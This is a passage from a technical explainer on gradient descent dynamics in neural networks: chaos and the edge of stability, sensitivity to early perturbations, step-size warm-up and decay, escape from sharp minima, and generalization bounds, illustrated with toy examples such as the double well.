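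The rotation also affects measurements of sharpness. A common method, *power iteration*, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector points in the sharpest direction. When Farid started each search from the previous step's answer, the sharpness appeared to be only 2 to 7 percent above the threshold because the method averaged over the changing directions. It may also underestimate the sharpness in other networks whose largest curvatures are close together.

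The digit classifier and the transformer differ in architecture, task, initial weights and step size, as well as in when the exponent was measured. Measuring one network with the same method from its first steps to the edge of stability would show whether the exponent really falls during training.

### Unpredictable outcomes in ReLU networks

Liang and Montúfar tested whether the outcome of training is as unpredictable in a ReLU network as in matrix factorization. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using 25 examples of each. They varied the step size between runs, but every run started from the same random weights and lasted up to 5,000 full-batch steps.

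At smaller step sizes, the outcome was predictable, with the final sharpness close to 2/η and the norm of the final parameters changing smoothly with η. At larger step sizes, a slight change in η could produce a very different norm, and the final sharpness took almost every value below 2/η. Liang and Montúfar's theorem predicts the same range of outcomes for factorization near its critical step size. The two regimes also appeared with momentum and with cross-entropy loss.

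A second experiment directly tested sensitivity to the starting point, which the first did not because changing the step size alters every update. Liang and Montúfar fixed the step size, added L2 regularization and trained the network for 3,000 steps from a grid of starting points on a random two-dimensional slice of parameter space. Starting points that led to the best solutions, to worse ones and to divergence formed a pattern that looked fractal. Similar patterns appeared without regularization, which doesn't happen in the simplest factorization problem.

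These maps show large differences between neighboring starting points, but not how fast the trajectories separated. Some of the differences may also be superficial. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights keeps the output the same but changes the norm and sharpness. Differences in the final loss are better evidence, because they mean the networks compute different functions.

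### Tiny changes early in ordinary training

Most networks train on random batches, with a step size that changes over time. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether tiny changes matter under these conditions. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The step size rose during a *warm-up* over the first 2 percent of training and then fell steadily. At a chosen point in training, they copied the network, changed the copy slightly and finished training both. Both networks received the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images, so any separation between them came from the change.

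The main measure was the *loss barrier*, which is computed along the straight line between the final parameters of the two networks. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. A barrier close to zero suggests that the networks ended in the same basin.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing the weights at the start of training led to a high barrier even if the change was only 0.01 percent of the scale of the initial weights. Changing a single weight was enough. The same changes produced much lower barriers when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10 percent of the initial scale produced any barrier.

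Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They made changes of size 10⁻⁷ to ResNet-20 and VGG-16, again using identical batches for both copies. For VGG-16, only changes made within about the first 2,500 steps led to a substantial barrier, which appeared only after those steps. For ResNet-20, the transition came between about 100 and 500 steps. The researchers conjecture that training passes from a chaotic to a stable phase at this point.

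#### Why this is not chaos around a minimum

These results show that training is sensitive to the starting point, but they are not evidence that the parameters move chaotically around a minimum. Each batch defines a different loss, so the update map changes from step to step. The step size also falls during training, and the sensitivity occurs early, when the parameters are far from the minimum where they end.

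This sensitivity may not require large steps. At the hilltop of the double well, downward curvature can send nearby trajectories to different minima however small the steps are. But step size does have some influence. Kwok and colleagues found that a warm-up ten times longer made ResNet-20 more stable. Larger batches and a wider, shallower network also improved stability. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network helped more than either alone, but it didn't remove the sensitivity at the very start of training.

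#### Do the networks make different predictions?

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their units. They reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. They consider it possible but unlikely that a better matching method would. The internal activations of the two networks also differed more after earlier and larger changes.

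Zhou and colleagues counted the test images that the two networks labeled differently. Early changes led to high rates of disagreement. Together, these tests are good evidence that a tiny early change can alter what a network learns, not just how its parameters represent it.

Distance in parameter space is a less reliable guide. Larger distances went with higher barriers in the vision models that Kwok and colleagues trained, but the two were almost unrelated in the language models they *fine-tuned* (trained further on a new task). Fine-tuning was generally less sensitive than training from random weights, but more initial training did not always lower the barriers. On two language tasks, the version of BERT with the longest initial training, 2 million steps, had the highest barriers.

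The distances also did not grow exponentially during training, contrary to what a simple linear theory of instability predicts. The curves for changes of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. A brief burst of exponential growth near the start might explain both results. On MNIST such a burst lasted only about 30 steps, so measurements spread over a whole training run could easily miss it. Kwok and colleagues do not determine the cause.

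## What does lowering the step size during training do?

Lowering the step size η can end chaotic motion within a few dozen updates, but where the run then settles can depend on exactly when η is lowered. Most large training runs follow a *step-size schedule* rather than keeping η constant. The schedule typically raises η during a short warm-up and lowers it toward the end, in a phase called *decay*.

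### Cutting the step size on the double well

At η = 1.5, the iterates on the double well wander irregularly between about 0.23 and 1.24. If η drops to 0.9, below the stability threshold of 1, each step near the minimum multiplies the error by 1 − 2η = −0.8. The iterates still overshoot the minimum at each step, but the error shrinks tenfold about every ten steps.

A deeper cut can make convergence faster or slower. At η = 0.5 the factor is zero, and an error of 0.1 falls below 10⁻⁶ in three steps. At η = 0.05 the factor is 0.9, and each tenfold reduction takes about 22 steps. Cutting η to 1.1 ends the chaos, but the iterates keep moving because they join the stable period-two orbit.

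At η = 1.7 the iterates visit both wells, so the minimum the run reaches depends on when η is cut. Starting from x = 0.5, the iterates are positive through step 11, negative from step 12 to step 14, positive from step 15 to step 17, and negative again at step 18. *The Map Behind the Flow* shows that for η below 1, the first step after the cut changes sides only if x² exceeds 1 + 1/η, which is more than 2. In the long run at η = 1.7, x² never exceeds about 1.72. The run therefore converges to the minimum on whichever side it occupies when η drops. Cutting η to 0.9 after step 14 leads to −1, while cutting it after step 15 leads to 1.

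A tiny change in the starting point eventually shifts the crossings too, so the result of cutting the step size at a fixed late step is as unpredictable as the trajectory. Both minima of the double well have zero loss, but if the loss were tilted so that one minimum was higher, the timing of the cut would also affect the final loss.

### Abrupt and gradual cuts

If η falls slowly from 1.7, the run goes through the stages of the double well in reverse. The iterate stops crossing between the wells at about η = 1.598, but it keeps moving within one well until η reaches 1. If η drops abruptly to 0.9, the iterate stays in the well it is in at that moment. On this symmetric loss, neither schedule favors one minimum over the other.

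On a rippled loss, lowering the step size gradually is clearly better than cutting it abruptly. Kong and Tao point out that lowering η first narrows the long-run distribution of the iterates and then, once η is below the threshold for chaos, lets them converge to a local minimum. For the parabola x²/2 with sine ripples of size ε = 10⁻⁶, the Gibbs formula gives the iterates a standard deviation of about 0.16 at η = 0.1. An abrupt cut to η = 10⁻⁶ traps the run in whichever small dip it occupies, typically about 0.16 from the center.

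Suppose η instead pauses at 0.001 on the way down. If the ripples still act as noise, the standard deviation falls to about 0.016 and the average large-scale loss falls a hundredfold. The final cut then traps the run much closer to the center. The pause has to be long enough, because at η = 0.001 the slope of the parabola shrinks the distance from the center by only 0.1 percent per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

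Lowering the step size can also shrink chaotic motion without ending it. Ma and colleagues tested a loss equal to 3w² when |w| is at most 1/3 and 1 − 2/(9|w|) farther out. Its minimum is stable only for η below 1/3. They lowered η from 2 to 0.5 after 500 steps and to 0.2 after 700. At both of the larger values, the gradient descent map stretches small gaps between points everywhere in the range of the motion, so no stable cycle can exist. The first cut reduces the farthest the iterates can get from the minimum from about 3.67 to 0.67, but they remain chaotic until the second cut lets them settle.

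### Warm-up

A warm-up can prevent divergence at the start of training. On the double well, a run with η = 0.9 diverges if it starts more than about 1.79 from zero. From x = 3, the first step lands at −18.6 and later steps go much farther. If the first two steps use η = 0.2 instead, they land at −1.8 and about −0.99. The step size can then rise to 0.9, and the run converges to −1.

The length of this warm-up hardly matters as long as it brings the run inside the escape boundary. Language-model training seems to be similar. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes warm-up as important but its exact length as not critical, and the decay period as critical to the final loss. The paper does not attribute this to an escape boundary, though, and a network's warm-up may have other effects. For example, a longer warm-up reduced the effect of tiny early changes in the image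 classifiers that Kwok and colleagues trained.

### Does sharpness rise again after a cut?

In a network, the curvature can change after the step size is lowered. At the edge of stability the sharpness is near 2/η, so halving η makes the product of step size and sharpness about 1. Each step then multiplies the oscillation in the sharpest direction by roughly zero, so it vanishes almost at once. But halving η also doubles the stability threshold, so the sharpness can rise until it reaches the edge again.

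The equations of self-stabilization give an estimate of how long the sharpness takes to climb to the new threshold. Away from the edge, the sharpness rises by ηα per step, where α measures the strength of progressive sharpening. Dividing η by k raises the threshold from 2/η to 2k/η and slows the climb by a factor of k. If α stayed constant, the number of steps would be proportional to k(k − 1), so the climb would take 45 times as long after a cut to one tenth as after a cut to one half. It could take even longer in practice, since α usually depends on gradients that shrink as training progresses.

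Fong and Yang observed a return to the edge with full-batch Adam. They trained fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units and lowered η exponentially between steps 2,000 and 5,000. Without momentum, the active curvature stayed at its threshold of 2 throughout the decay. With momentum of 0.9 and η falling from 0.001 to 0.0002, the active curvature dipped briefly and then returned to 2.

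The exception was a run with momentum of 0.9 whose step size fell from 0.01 to 0.001. It had not reached the edge when the decay began. Its active curvature approached 2, dropped well below it, and had climbed back only to 1.9 by the end, whereas a matching run with constant η settled at the edge. Fong and Yang conclude that decay changes when training reaches the edge, but not whether the feedback works once it gets there. This may not hold for plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's feedback and can return to the edge only if the loss becomes sharper.

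Large language models do not always return to the edge of stability after the step size is lowered. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined models with 43 million to 787 million parameters during *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, compensated for its downward curvature and simulated further training with a range of step sizes. They counted a model as being at the edge if the smallest step size that made the simulation diverge was close to the one in use.

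Before decay, the models were often at the edge. After an abrupt cut, the critical step size was well above the new η, so training had become stable. In some runs, the critical step size later fell back toward η and training returned to the edge. After a large enough cut, the critical step size stayed well above η for the rest of the run. Training also moved away from the edge during a gradual cosine decay.

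This pattern fits the estimate above, in which large cuts take disproportionately long to undo. Lee and Lee's constant-step experiments also fit the estimate, since runs with a small η were still below the threshold after 200,000 steps.

Direct measurements on larger models are difficult. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) continued pretraining SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps. One run kept η constant, and the other lowered it linearly to zero over the second half. The comparison took more than 50 hours on four GPUs, but 2,000 steps were probably too few to track sharpness reliably. A change of training data may also have affected the result.

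### A change of direction

On a quadratic with a single minimum, lowering the step size of a run that is already stable changes its speed but not the point it heads for. In a neural network, the timing of the cut can affect where the run goes next. Ma and colleagues trained a VGG-11 image classifier and lowered the step size after 250, 300 or 350 passes through the data. In a three-dimensional projection of the parameters, the runs moved in very different directions after the cut.

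Ma and colleagues built the projection from the main directions of motion before and after the cuts, which makes the differences easy to see. It therefore shows that the paths differ, but not how much the difference matters for the trained network. In another experiment, they started from the same weights and lowered η from 0.1 to 0.01 after either 250 or 500 passes. The later cut led to better accuracy on test images, even though accuracy had almost stopped improving before either cut.

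They explain this with a loss that has two crossing valleys, one wide and flat, the other narrow and sharp. With a large step size, the run moves quickly along the wide valley toward the narrow one. With a small step size, it can descend into the narrow valley but moves slowly along the wide one. In a simulation with full-batch gradient descent, they cut the step size η from 2.5 to 0.25 at step 650, 700 or 750. The loss was similar at all three steps, but the time to converge afterward differed greatly. A flat loss curve therefore does not show that a run is ready for a smaller step size.

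The central flow offers another possible explanation for a change of direction, which requires neither a second valley nor chaos. Lowering η raises the limit on sharpness, so the parameters can move in a direction that was previously blocked.

### Why does the loss fall so sharply during decay?

A common schedule for training language models, *warmup-stable-decay*, keeps η constant for most of training and lowers it rapidly at the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then drops sharply during the decay. Much of the drop seems to come from progress that the large steps had already made but had also kept from showing up in the loss.

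Deterministic oscillation at the edge of stability could hide this progress by keeping the iterates on the sides of a valley. Lowering the step size shrinks the oscillation and brings the iterates closer to the valley floor.

Noise from random batches could have the same effect. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss as a *river valley*, with steep hillsides and a gently descending river at the bottom. At every point on the river, the gradient lies along the flattest direction of the Hessian. Random batches push the parameters up the hillsides while ordinary descent carries them downstream.

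Their simplest example has the form

L(x₁, x₂) = x₁²/2 − x₂

when the hillside has curvature 1. The river is the line x₁ = 0, and each update moves the parameters η farther along it. If the gradient in the x₁ direction contains noise with variance σ², the long-run spread in that direction adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss. The progress per step and the extra loss are both proportional to η.

With σ² = 400, for example, the extra loss is about 10 at η = 0.1 and about 1 at η = 0.01. The smaller step size gives a lower loss for roughly the first 100 steps, but then the larger one's faster progress along the river outweighs its extra noise. If η falls from 0.1 to 0.01 at step 200, the loss drops by about 9 over the next few hundred steps, although progress along the river now lowers it by only 0.01 per step.

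For a valley with d parameters and a straight river, Wen and colleagues give the extra loss as (d − 1)ησ²/2, plus an error term. A direct calculation for a quadratic hillside with a small step size gives half that amount. Both amounts are proportional to η, which explains why the loss drops when the step size is lowered.

To continue training with a large step size after a decay, people usually return to a checkpoint from before the decay. Wen and colleagues instead raised η again directly from the decayed checkpoint, in models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. This gave a lower validation loss for the same amount of computation. The theory also explains this result, because in the river-valley picture the parameters keep moving downstream during the decay, so going back discards useful progress.

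They suggest that the valley arises because some words are more predictable than others. In a model that learns the distribution of residents' names in each city, the total curvature at the minimum is 1 − ΣP² for each city, where the P are the probabilities of its names. This is about 0.02 if 99 percent of residents share a name and 0.9 if ten names are equally common. The nearly certain facts form the flat river, along which the model learns quickly with large steps. The uncertain choices form the steep hillsides and need smaller steps.

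A third account comes from convex optimization. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* summarizes work showing that a standard upper bound on the final loss for convex, possibly non-smooth functions has the same shape as the warmup-stable-decay curve. The function |x| shows why such a bound can depend on η even without noise. With a constant step size η, gradient descent usually ends up alternating between two points a distance η apart, on either side of zero, so the average loss is η/2.

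### Which explanation does the evidence support?

The sharp drop alone is not evidence of chaos, because regular oscillation and noise can also spread the parameters more widely at larger step sizes.

Wen and colleagues tested the river-valley picture by comparing checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (pieces of text). With a constant η, the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints formed a valley. When η decayed over the same interval, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. This supports the idea that steep sides hide progress along the floor, but either deterministic swings or noise could have put the constant-η checkpoints on opposite sides of the valley.

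The theory attributes the extra loss to noise partly because of its assumptions. Its result for deterministic gradient descent assumes η is below γ/(2γₘₐₓ²), where γₘₐₓ bounds the curvature and γ is a lower bound on the gap between the flattest direction and the others. This limit is less than a quarter of the stability threshold 2/γₘₐₓ, so it excludes sustained oscillation at the edge of stability.

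Full-batch experiments show that the iterates can swing without noise. Fong and Yang trained a network with hidden layers of 200 units for 30,000 steps and evaluated the loss halfway between consecutive iterates. Without momentum, the loss at the midpoint over the last 10,000 steps was about half the loss at the iterates, and with momentum of 0.9 it was about two thirds. Since the training used no random batches, deterministic swings must have caused the difference.

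The same measurement could help separate the two causes in ordinary training. Averaging two consecutive iterates almost cancels a regular two-step swing. It cancels much less of the noise in a direction where the loss curves gently, because the position changes slowly there and consecutive iterates are usually on the same side of the minimum. If each step keeps 90 percent of the displacement and adds fresh noise, averaging removes only 5 percent of the extra loss.

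Cai and colleagues found that their language models were at the edge for more of training with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than with 256. After the early phase, the simulations with batch sizes below a threshold remained stable at every step size tested, so the extra loss in those runs is more likely to come from noise than from oscillation at the edge. With larger batches, both could contribute, especially since differences in curvature between batches also affect the edge in this method.

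A more direct test would repeat the same decay with the same η at several batch sizes. Larger batches reduce the noise, so they should shrink the part of the drop that comes from noise but not the part that comes from deterministic swings.

Changes in training data complicate comparisons between published runs. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small language model for European languages, attributes its sharp drop during decay to a larger share of high-quality text in that phase. That explanation is unlikely for the GPT-2 test by Wen and colleagues, which used a single dataset.

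The second is the size of the parameters. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divided the step size by the norm of the parameters. When this ratio followed the same schedule in different runs, their loss curves nearly coincided, typically to within a few thousandths, even if their step sizes differed substantially. So if the weights grow during a run with constant η, the run can behave as though its step size were falling.

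### Averaging instead of decay

Averaging the parameters can reduce the effect of oscillation without changing η. In Fong and Yang's full-batch experiment, a moving average lowered the loss about as much as the midpoint did.

The double well shows the limits of averaging the iterates. On the period-two orbit at η = 1.1, the average loss of the iterates is about 0.021. Their average position is about 0.965, where the loss is only 0.0012, but this still misses the minimum at 1 because the orbit is not symmetric around it. At η = 2, the iterates visit both wells equally often, and their average is zero, at the top of the hill between them.

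One alternative is to average predictions. If we treat the double well as a model that predicts x² with a target of 1, the average prediction is about 0.955 at η = 1.1 and exactly 1 at η = 2, even though the average parameter at η = 2 is the point between the wells where the loss is highest. Averaging predictions works better here because x and −x give the same prediction. The exact result at η = 2 is special to this model and doesn't mean that chaos generally makes averages accurate.

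Chen and colleagues tried this method in networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For each test example, they averaged the predictions from all the parameter settings that the run had visited. This smoothed the test loss at step sizes of 48 and 60, but a smaller step size of 36 gave the best test results. The method also takes a lot of computation, because averaging over t steps requires t predictions for each example.

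Averaging does not change the training run, so the network stays in a region that is stable enough for the large step size. Lowering the step size removes oscillation and also lets the network move into sharper regions. The two methods can therefore produce different networks even when they remove the same amount of oscillation.

### Long steps without chaos

Some schedules alternate long and short steps. According to Chen and colleagues, the strongest proofs that this can speed up gradient descent come from Altschuler and Parrilo and from Grimmer and colleagues. The loss may rise after a long step, but later steps reduce it by more than it rose.

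For example, on a quadratic with curvatures between 1 and 10, the best constant step size is 2/11, or about 0.18, and two such steps reduce the error to at most 67 percent of its original size. Alternating between steps of about 0.43 and 0.12 reduces it to at most 50 percent every two steps. The longer step is more than twice the stability threshold of 0.2, and it multiplies the error in the sharpest direction by −3.3. The shorter step multiplies that error by −0.15, so the two steps together still halve it.

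A step size of 0.43 would make the error grow without limit if it were used at every step. Alternating it with the shorter step speeds up convergence, and nearby trajectories move together. A single step above the threshold is therefore not enough to cause chaos.

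## Does irregular motion help or harm training?

Large steps can improve training, but little of the evidence shows that chaos is the cause. Longer steps, regular oscillation and chaos tend to appear one after another as the step size η grows, so their effects are easy to confuse. On the double well, gradient descent overshoots but converges at η = 0.9, alternates between two points at η = 1.1, and moves irregularly at η = 1.5. An experiment that only compares a small η with a large one can't show which of these changes caused a benefit.

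### Escaping from a poor minimum

A minimum repels gradient descent if it is too sharp for the step size. Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, use this to prove that large steps can lead to a better minimum. Their proof concerns functions with a wide valley around a global minimum x* and, far from it, a small, sharp dip around a local minimum x†.

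Inside the dip, the gradient satisfies

∇L(x)·(x − x†) ≥ m‖x − x†‖²

The slope is therefore at least m times the distance to the bottom, and each step multiplies that distance by at least ηm − 1. If η exceeds 2/m, the distance grows until the iterate leaves the dip.

Outside the dip, the same inequality holds for the global minimum x*, with a smaller constant μ in place of m. The slope there is also at most K times the distance to x*. After one step, the squared distance to x* is at most

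(1 − 2ημ + η²K²)‖x − x*‖²

For η up to μ/K², the factor in brackets is at most 1 − ημ, so every step outside the dip moves closer to the global minimum.

Gradient descent can therefore escape the dip with step sizes above 2/m and up to μ/K². If the valley has curvature 1 and m = 10, this range is 0.2 to 1. At η = 0.5, each step inside the dip at least quadruples the distance to its bottom, and each step outside halves the distance to the global minimum. At η = 0.05, an iterate that starts near the bottom of the dip stays there. Escape also requires the dip to be far enough from the global minimum, relative to its width, that the iterate moves past the dip before it can fall back in.

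This is evidence about step length. Once in the valley, gradient descent converges steadily because η is at most half the valley's stability threshold. The proof doesn't rely on lasting oscillation or chaos.

Large steps can also jump over a bad region. With one parameter, gradient flow must pass through every point between its start and the minimum, but gradient descent can skip some. Mohtashami and colleagues bound the chance of landing in such a region. Suppose the farthest start is ten times as far from the global minimum as the region's nearest edge. With one parameter and ημ = 0.5, the chance is at most 20 times the region's share of the starting interval. With ημ = 0.1, the factor is about 7.6 million, so the bound is almost uninformative. With d parameters, these factors are raised to the power d, which makes the bound useless for an ordinary network unless the region is extremely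 small.

#### Is it the step or the noise?

In ordinary training, a larger η also amplifies the noise from random batches. Mohtashami and colleagues constructed a one-parameter loss on which noise cannot replace large steps. If gradient descent starts near the local minimum and takes small steps, it never reaches the global minimum, however strong the noise. With large steps, it reaches the global minimum from every starting point, provided the noise stays within certain limits.

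They then tried to separate the two effects in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They compared training at η = 0.01 with training at η = 0.001 that kept each batch for ten consecutive steps, so that the batch's bias moved the weights about as far as in one step at η = 0.01. Averaged over three runs, reusing batches gave a better model than ordinary training at η = 0.001, but η = 0.01 gave the best. The noise was not matched exactly, because ten short steps equal one long step only if the gradient hardly changes along the way.

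Mohtashami and colleagues removed the noise by using full-batch gradients. After 20 passes through the data at η = 0.001, they continued from the same weights with either η = 0.001 or η = 0.01. The larger step size sharply increased the loss and sent the parameters in a different direction. The parameters stayed on the new path even when η returned to 0.001 after 400 steps. This fits an escape from a sharp region, but it is not evidence of chaos. Mohtashami and colleagues also leave open whether the minima that large steps avoid perform worse on new data.

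Chaos has a clearer role in Kong and Tao's rippled losses, where it can carry the iterates from one large valley to another. But both valleys in their simulation were equally deep, so crossing did not lead to a lower minimum. Measurements of the Hessian also suggest that ordinary networks do not have such dense ripples.

### Does oscillation favor flatter minima?

For the two-layer chain with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², every oscillation of moderate size moves the weights toward a flatter minimum. Each update multiplies the imbalance Δ = w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², where r = w₁w₂ − 1 is the error, so oscillation shrinks the imbalance while |ηr| stays below √2. The factor comes from squaring the new weights, w₁ − ηrw₂ and w₂ − ηrw₁, and subtracting, which cancels the cross terms. At a minimum, w₁w₂ = 1, so

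(w₁² + w₂²)² = Δ² + 4

The sharpness at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², or √(Δ² + 4), so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum.

*The Map Behind the Flow* follows what happens when gradient descent starts near a minimum that is slightly too sharp for η. The error r begins to swing, the swings reduce the imbalance, and the sharpness falls. Once it is below 2/η, the swings die out. Let ε = η·sharpness − 2 measure how far a minimum is above the threshold, and let M = 2(1 − η²)/η². For η a little below 1, averaging over the swings gives a relation between the starting and final values of ε that simplifies to

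ε_final = −ε_start/(1 + 4ε_start/M)

At η = 0.9, the sharpness threshold is about 2.22. If gradient descent starts near the minimum (1.31, 0.76), where the sharpness is 2.3, it should end near (1.23, 0.81), where the sharpness is about 2.17. The burst lowers the sharpness below the threshold but stops well short of the flattest minimum, (1, 1).

This benefit comes from temporary, regular oscillation. Chaotic motion can also reduce the imbalance, as it did in simulations with η below 2, but more chaos does not necessarily reduce it more. The effect disappears at η = 2, where the motion follows angle tripling and the average of log |1 − η²r²| is exactly zero.

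#### Why the preference disappears near the critical step size

Liang and Montúfar reached a seemingly opposite conclusion for the same loss. When the step size is near the critical value for a distant starting point, gradient descent can end at a minimum of any sharpness from 2 to 2/η.

The formula for the imbalance accounts for both results. Near the boundary of convergence, ηr ranges from −2 to 2, so one update can triple the imbalance. Under angle tripling, a typical trajectory on the boundary has |ηr| above √2 in half of its steps, which increase the imbalance, and below √2 in the other half, which reduce it. The average logarithm of the factor is again zero, so there is no systematic movement toward balance. With a target of 1, the ranges fit together as follows:

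| Step size | Effect on the imbalance |
|---|---|
| very small | almost none |
| larger, with ηr always between −√2 and √2 | it shrinks whenever the error is not zero |
| just below the critical value for a distant start | it can grow or shrink, and the final sharpness is unpredictable |
| between 1 and 2, starting near balance | it shrinks on average, but the weights never settle |

Balancing can also fail away from the critical value if the network has to fit several numbers at once. When one layer is a vector and the other a single number, *The Map Behind the Flow* shows that the imbalance formula gains a positive term whenever the error points in a different direction from the vector. This term can offset the shrinkage.

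Flatness is not a benefit in itself, since all minima of the two-layer chain compute the same function and moving to a flatter one changes no predictions. With a nonlinear unit, the choice of minimum can affect the representation. For the loss ½(v·tanh(w) − 1)², the minima with large w have a sharpness close to 1, and the flattest minimum, near w = 1.22, has a sharpness of about 0.83. Step sizes between 2 and about 2.41 therefore make the minima where the unit is saturated unstable but leave those near w = 1.22 stable. The step size is again what causes this selection.

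### Faster progress beyond the first threshold

In a wide linear network, the strongest direction of the target limits the step size, while weaker directions learn more slowly. A larger step size can be worthwhile because the weaker directions converge faster, even though the strongest one oscillates.

For two layers that share each singular value s equally, let A = ηs. Close to the minimum, each step multiplies the error by |1 − 2A| for A up to 1. Above 1, that direction approaches a period-two orbit instead, and each step multiplies its distance from the orbit by an average of

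√|9 − 2(1 + A)²|

until the orbit becomes unstable at A ≈ 1.236. This factor is zero at A ≈ 1.121, so convergence to the orbit is extremely fast there.

Suppose the target has singular values 1 and 0.5. Below the first threshold, the best step size is η = 2/3, at which the slower error shrinks to 1/3 of its size at every step. *The Map Behind the Flow* finds a better value at η ≈ 1.12. The strong direction then converges to its orbit at close to the fastest rate, and the error in the weak direction shrinks to 12 percent of its size at every step. Reducing the slower error a millionfold takes about 7 steps instead of 13. By this measure, the best step size is beyond the threshold whenever the second singular value is less than about 0.572 times the first.

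"Best" here refers to how fast each direction reaches its own long-run motion. At η = 1.12, the network's output in the strong direction alternates between about 0.63 and 1.26 instead of reaching its target of 1. Reaching a low loss then requires lowering η.

The gain comes from a stable period-two orbit. Raising η into the chaotic range, where the strong direction has no stable orbit to converge to, does not extend the gain. Chaos can also permanently switch off a ReLU unit once η exceeds about 1.598. In simulations, units survived longer the closer η was to this limit. An MNIST classifier trained fastest near the onset of positive exponents, but this result does not show that chaos helps, because η changed along with the amount of chaos.

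### Performance on new data

A model *generalizes* well if it performs nearly as well on new data as on its training data. The difference is the *generalization gap*.

Chen and colleagues compared test losses across step sizes in their networks with squared units, using 500 test examples and three levels of label noise. Training roughly in the catapult phase, where the loss rises temporarily before converging, generally gave the lowest test loss. With noisy labels, the test loss sometimes fell faster at first in the periodic phase. Averaging predictions also helped more in the periodic phase than in the catapult phase, but the catapult phase without averaging still gave the lowest loss.

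In the conclusion of the same paper, Chen and colleagues write instead that the periodic and chaotic phases gave the highest test accuracy. The detailed comparison is better evidence because it identifies the step sizes and noise levels. Even in that comparison, the phases are approximate, since the theory that defines them requires orthogonal examples. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Lim and colleagues in which adding controlled chaos improved test accuracy. That chaos came from a separate system, so the experiments show that a kind of noise can help, but not that the chaos created by large steps does.

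#### Stability without convergence

Many theories of generalization assume that training converges and are based on how much the final parameters depend on any one training example. In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) use long-run averages instead of the final parameters. They average the loss on an example, which may or may not be in the training set, over the whole trajectory. They then consider how this average changes if one of the n training examples is replaced and the model is retrained. The stability coefficient β is the largest change that such a replacement can make to the average loss on any example.

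If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most

β + 2(nβ + M)√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

For n = 50,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.024 if β = 1/n and 0.62 if β = 0.001. It is therefore useful only if a single example has very little influence.

The theory assumes that almost every starting point leads to the same average loss on each example. The double well at η = 1.5 satisfies this by symmetry, even though trajectories in different wells never visit the same parameters. Chandramoorthy and colleagues saw something similar in four VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random batches. The weights followed very different paths, but the test accuracies settled into the same distribution. The assumption can fail elsewhere. On one small logistic regression dataset, Meng and colleagues found a cycle of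 period two from one start and period eight from another, and the two cycles need not have the same average losses.

Chaos could help through *mixing*, in which a system's state depends less and less on its earlier states. Chandramoorthy and colleagues bound β by a multiple of 1/(n(1 − q)), where q is between 0 and 1 and is smaller if an idealized version of the loss sequence mixes faster. Chaos can make a system mix quickly, but so can noise from random batches.

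A large step does not guarantee a small β either. In logistic regression at η = 100 with about a third of the labels positive, changing one label alters that fraction slightly, which can move the stable three-step cycle a long way. The average loss on a positive example then changes by about two thirds of the distance the cycle moves, because w is far below zero on two of every three steps.

In experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, Chandramoorthy and colleagues replaced between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels with wrong ones. Estimates of β rose with the share of corrupted labels, as did the test error. The correlation between test losses at different times ranked the datasets in the same order as the generalization gap. These results fit the theory, but the corruption may have caused both trends. The method also needs the test loss, so it cannot predict performance without test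 data. All these runs used random batches and momentum, so they do not isolate deterministic chaos.

#### Counting models with a fractal dimension

Another approach measures the size of the set that the parameters keep moving through. Covering a line segment with pieces of width δ takes about 1/δ pieces, and covering a square takes about 1/δ². The exponent is the set's dimension, which need not be a whole number for a fractal. A set with a lower dimension contains fewer distinguishable models, so it is less likely to contain one that fits the training data by luck.

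Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, bounded the generalization gap using a dimension computed from the training trajectory, and this dimension predicted the gap in their experiments. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, found that part of the correlation between the dimension and the gap arose because training settings varied between the networks. They also found that the dimension failed to predict the performance of networks trained from poor starting weights.

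Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, derive a dimension from the way the update stretches distances. At each point, the singular values of I − ηH are the factors by which one update stretches or shrinks small distances in different directions. For the k-th largest factor, let gₖ be the largest value of its logarithm on the attractor, averaged over the random batches. Let j be the largest number for which g₁ + … + gⱼ is not negative. The *sharpness dimension* is then

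D = j + (g₁ + … + gⱼ)/|gⱼ₊₁|

For rates of 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.5, the first three add up to 0.2, so D = 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. If g₁ is negative, D is zero.

The theorem bounds the generalization gap at the worst point of the attractor. Its main term is

4B√(D log(1/δ)/n),

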